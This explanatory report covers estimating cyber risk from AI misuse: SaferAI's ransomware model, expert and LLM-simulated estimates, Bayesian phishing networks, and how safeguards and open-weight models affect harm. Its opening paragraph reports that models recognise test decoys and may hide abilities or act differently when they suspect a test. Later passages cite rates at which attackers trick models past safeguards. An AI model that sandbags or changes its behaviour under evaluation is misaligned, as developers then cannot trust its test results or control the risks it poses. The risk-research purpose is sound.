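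That result is reassuring only if Astra did not recognise the targets as bait. A model that detects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or hide an ability that would lead its developer to restrict it. It might also attack more freely because it concludes that nothing is real. Antani says that in 90% of cases the models in his company's research noted that a decoy looked like a trap, but they usually took it anyway. If models can recognise decoys that well, evaluators cannot assume that the models will mistake a simulated company for a real one.

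## How does a test result become an estimate of risk?

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a test score measures neither. Even if a flawless test showed that a model could take over a well-protected company network nine times out of ten, evaluators would not know how many people would use it that way, how often they would try or how much damage each success would do. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy range in all 11 completed runs, but nobody can calculate from that result how many real break-ins to expect.

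A company that acts when a model crosses a capability threshold also cannot tell from the score how much harm its safeguards prevent, or whether they are enough. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Malcolm Murray of the research organisation SaferAI and colleagues, December 2025) makes this criticism and offers a way to estimate the harm.

### Four factors multiplied

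The method treats the expected harm from one kind of attack as a product:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

As in the earlier blackout example, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. For four stages,

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × P(stage 4 | stage 3),

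where the vertical bar means "given success at". The condition matters because an intruder who has got past a bank's outer defences is probably more skilled than the average person who tries.

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, and their chances at the four stages are 50%, 50%, 40% and 50%. An attempt then succeeds 5% of the time. If each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is

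100 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $50 million a year.

Now suppose AI brings in 20 more attackers, lets each make 12 attempts, adds ten percentage points to the chance at every stage and raises the damage to $1.1 million. The chance of success becomes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 10.8%, and the expected harm is

120 × 12 × 0.108 × $1.1 million ≈ $171 million a year.

That is 3.4 times as much, although no single factor rose to much more than double its original value. An evaluator who looked at each stage separately would have seen four modest gains and might have judged each one immaterial.

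Murray and colleagues use logarithms to divide the increase among the factors, because the logarithms of multiplied numbers add up. The chance of success became 2.16 times as high, so its share of the increase is ln 2.16 ÷ ln 3.42, or about 63%. The number of attackers and the number of attempts account for about 15% each, and the damage accounts for the rest.

### A ransomware baseline

Each estimate starts from a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms by experienced gangs of about ten people, Murray and colleagues put the baseline at

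10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 6.4% comes from separate estimates for each stage of the attack. For example, a gang that has gained a foothold and extra privileges has a 65% chance of spreading through the network, and later an 80% chance of locking the files in a way that defeats the firm's backups. Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000. The ransom adds only $165,000 on average, because about 30% of victims pay, and they pay about $550,000 each.

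Murray and colleagues checked whether these figures were plausible. The figures imply about $2.1 million in ransoms a year for each gang, or $21 million for all 100 people. If the roughly 3,000 people in this trade earned at the same rate, victims would pay about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. The check supports the total but not the individual factors multiplied to get it, since 20 gangs making 100 attempts each would give the same total.

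The data behind these risk estimates are poor. Attackers do not publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks or never discover them. One security company puts the average ransom payment by firms of all sizes at about $550,000, while another puts it at about $2.7 million.

### Asking experts what a benchmark score means

The hardest step is to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given test score. For most attacks, no experiment has measured this, so Murray and colleagues relied on expert judgment. They linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench's puzzles or BountyBench's real software flaws. They asked, in effect, what the factor would be if an AI model could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

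Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates. They considered only the small-firm ransomware scenario, which still had ten factors with five levels of difficulty each, or 50 combinations. For each combination, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

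In the discussion, some experts thought AI would bring in few new gangs, because the main barrier is getting accepted by an established criminal group rather than technical skill. One group, LockBit, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Others thought newcomers could manage alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed about the number of attempts. Some pointed out that AI could automate the slowest technical work, while others doubted that gangs would want the police attention that more attacks would attract.

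The experts had the most trouble with extortion. Several found it hard to judge how well a model would negotiate a ransom from how well it solves hacking puzzles. Murray and colleagues linked the size of the ransom to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they concede that probably neither benchmark has much to do with ransom size. The quality of the experts' answers also varied. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

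For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They could compare the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

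Finally, a computer combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values, then repeated these steps many thousands of times. The result is a range of possible yearly losses. A few very large losses can dominate the average. If nine draws in ten give a loss of $100 million and the tenth gives $5 billion, the average is $590 million, which is far from any of the draws.

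### Higher risk in seven scenarios out of nine

The nine scenarios run from a lone swindler to a leading state's top cyber unit:

| Attacker | Attack | Target | Estimated risk with AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Diverting invoice payments by deceptive email | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Higher; the largest increase of the nine |
| OC2 | Theft of data, then extortion | Clinics, law firms, schools and similar | Higher |
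| OC2 | Theft of passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A regional electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A utility in several US states with 7 to 9 million customers | Higher |
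| OC5 | Espionage | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Lower |

Murray and colleagues found no sign that AI consistently helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The factor that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. That last result seems to conflict with the record of real attacks, where the evidence is strongest for an increase in volume. The two are compatible if AI adds attackers rather than attempts per attacker, but the simulated experts may also have underestimated how many attacks one person can run with a team of agents.

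The two decreases are probably not real. The simulated experts did write that early AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers an average even if the best guess stays the same. The risk models calculate the average of a quantity from the ends of its range, *a* and *b*, and its most likely value, *m*:

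average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline range for the number of attacks is 50 to 600, with 100 most likely, which gives an average of 175. If a simulated expert thinks AI would raise the most likely number to 110, but gives a range of only 90 to 130, the average is 110. The number of attacks would then appear to fall by 37%, even though the expert expected more of them.

Murray and colleagues modelled small and large utilities separately to see whether AI would lead attackers to choose bigger targets. As AI improved, the estimated number of attackers rose more for large utilities than for small ones, but the estimated number of successful attacks rose less. On these figures, AI would encourage more groups to attack a major grid but would not help them as much to succeed. A similar comparison for ransomware showed little sign of a shift towards large firms.

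For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' figures for the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. If the human experts were, and the gap is similar for the other eight scenarios, the simulated experts' figures for those scenarios are serious underestimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as illustrations that others can criticise.

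The estimates are also out of date, because they describe AI as of October 2025, when the best model had solved about half of Cybench's tasks and the best published result on BountyBench was finding one in eight of its flaws. When Murray and colleagues assumed a "saturated" setting, in which an AI model reliably solves even the hardest tasks they used, they estimated significantly higher risk.

The strongest models of late 2026 have probably reached that setting, which requires consistent success on particular Cybench and BountyBench tasks. This is an inference from different tests. GPT-6 Astra has found previously unknown flaws in a leading browser and taken over a hardened network, both of which look harder than most benchmark tasks. If the inference is right, the risk models would give the same estimate for a model that barely solves every task and for a far more capable one, so they need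 harder benchmarks.

### A network for phishing

Murray and colleagues connected their factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a set of possible states and arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that developers use such networks more widely to decide when a risk has become intolerable. Under their proposal, the network would cover defences as well as attacks, and analysts would update it whenever a new test result or incident arrives.

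In the phishing example, the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email, which depends on variables such as how well an AI model writes and how well the company filters its email. The evidence for these variables came from published research. In one experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing. The same researchers found that an AI model detected 97% of phishing messages without flagging any genuine ones.

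Jackson and colleagues did not put numbers into the network or calculate a risk. A small invented case, using their two click rates, shows how it would work. Suppose AI writes 30% of the phishing emails sent to a company, and the company's filter lets through 40% of those but only 20% of the ordinary ones. The chance that a phishing email gets through and that the employee clicks is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.065 + 0.017 = 8.2%.

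If a better filter caught AI-written emails as often as ordinary ones, the chance of a click would fall to 4.9%. The company can also use the network to infer who or what probably wrote an email that an employee clicked. The probability that AI wrote it is 0.065 ÷ 0.082, or about 79%, although AI wrote fewer than a third of the emails. An investigator who counted only successful attacks would therefore greatly overestimate the share of phishing emails that AI writes.

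Engineers and ecologists already use these networks for rare events with little data, such as ship collisions and chains of explosions in chemical plants. Attackers adapt, which makes AI misuse harder to model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a network soon becomes obsolete if nobody maintains it, and that the companies behind industry reports, a major source of data, may exaggerate threats to sell protection. They suggest testing a network by giving it only the data available before a real campaign, such as GTG-1002, and checking whether it would have predicted the campaign.

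Even with an accurate network, a company would still have a decision to make. It could estimate that a model will add $200 million a year to phishing losses, but as Jackson and colleagues say, whether people should have to accept that loss is a question for society, not statistics.

### An equivalent for influence operations

Nobody has developed a comparable risk model for influence operations. An analyst could write a similar formula:

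expected yearly harm = number of campaigns × real people reached by each × average change per person × harm per unit of change.

The estimate leaves out the number of posts, which AI increases most, because posts matter only if they increase the number of real people reached. The categories of Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale could serve as stages in the estimate. Analysts might use past campaigns to estimate how often a story leaves its first platform, how often a newspaper then repeats it and how often a politician does, allowing for stories that skip a stage.

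The average change per person would have to be a change in hostility or trust, not in opinion about a policy. The estimates of cost per persuaded person by Chen and colleagues come closest to such a model because they combine reach with persuasion, but they concern support for a policy. The experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues measured hostility, but in feeds that the researchers controlled.

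The final factor is the most difficult. Suppose 20 campaigns each reach 500,000 people and make them feel 0.1 degrees colder towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. The total is

20 × 500,000 × 0.1 = 1 million person-degrees.

A single campaign that made 20,000 people 50 degrees colder would have the same total. The effects of the 20 campaigns might go unnoticed, while the single one could lead to a riot. Financial losses are much easier to add, since two firms that each lose $1 million lose $2 million in total. Multiplication alone cannot model social division, because a model would need to describe how hostility spreads and when it turns into violence.

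Data on influence operations are also worse than data on cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues chose computer security partly because companies and governments have invested heavily in collecting data on incidents. Platforms hold the best data on who saw a covert post, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a view came from a person. If the number of people reached is uncertain by a factor of 100 and the effect on each by a factor of ten, the product could be uncertain by a factor of 1,000. By comparison, Murray and colleagues' range for the average ransom payment spans a factor of eight. Experts could still supply ranges for an influence model, but they would have no reliable baseline.

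### Who can get the model

Murray and colleagues assume in all their estimates that attackers can use an AI model's full abilities. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left it out because attackers can still get around the safeguards of even the leading models.

Including the access factor can change the result a great deal. In the invented example, AI added $121 million to a baseline of $50 million. The access factor should apply only to the $121 million, because an attacker refused by the model can still attack without it. Suppose each attempt to trick the model has an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, the rate in OpenAI's tests of Astra. If OpenAI bans an attacker after two attempts, about 16% of attackers get the help they want, and AI adds about $20 million. With ten attempts, the share rises to 59%, and AI adds about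 $71 million. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how quickly OpenAI detects and bans the attacker.

Limiting a model's release to trusted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can bring access close to zero for everyone except thieves and corrupt insiders. Each scenario still needs its own access factor, because a hobbyist may give up after one refusal, while a state can steal a model or train its own.

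Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" but thinks it impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can turn to open-weight models. The value of safeguards therefore depends partly on how long attackers must wait for an open model that is good enough. AISI puts the wait at four to six months. Rescorla says the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, have historically trailed the leaders by around six months to a year on a general index of ability, although some recent ones compete with the leaders on certain tasks.

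Suppose an equally capable open model appears after five months and every attacker switches to it at once. With quick bans on the hosted model, AI adds harm at a rate of $20 million a year for five months and $121 million a year for the other seven:

(5/12 × $20 million) + (7/12 × $121 million) ≈ $79 million.

Safeguards would have prevented about $42 million of harm in the first year, roughly a third of the harm AI would otherwise have added. If the lag were a full year, they would have prevented about $101 million.

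This calculation leaves out what defenders do during the delay. Murray and colleagues also don't model new defences, because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. Without repairs, the delay only postpones the harm. But if firms used the five months to repair their systems, and this cut the chance of a successful AI-assisted attack from 10.8% to 8%, the yearly harm once the open model appeared would be $127 million instead of $171 million.

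### False precision

It is reasonable to doubt all of these numbers. The uplift estimates for eight of the nine scenarios come from a language model role-playing five people. The benchmarks are only weakly related to some of the factors. Errors also compound because the factors are multiplied together. If each of four factors is 50% too high, the product is about five times the correct value. A figure such as $171 million looks like a measurement, and people may quote it without the warnings that came with it.

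Murray and colleagues reply that experts can see exactly where they disagree when estimates are published as numbers rather than in terms such as "material uplift". In the ransomware study, the experts could trace much of their disagreement to whether technical skill or acceptance by other criminals limits the number of gangs, a question researchers can investigate. Jackson and colleagues add that a network expresses each variable as a range of probabilities rather than a single figure, which discourages overconfidence.

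The reply is convincing about the factors but less so about the totals. A range protects against overconfidence only if it is wide enough, and the simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, possibly because one language model produced all their answers. Ranges also do not reveal structural mistakes in the risk model. If attackers can skip a stage everyone assumed was necessary, all the estimates will be too low.

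How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose the safeguards in the example cost $10 million a year, and the $42 million of harm they prevent could be anywhere from $14 million to $126 million. They are worth the money anywhere in that range, so the uncertainty does not matter. If they cost $60 million, the uncertainty could change the decision, so the developer should find out which factor accounts for most of it before relying on the total.
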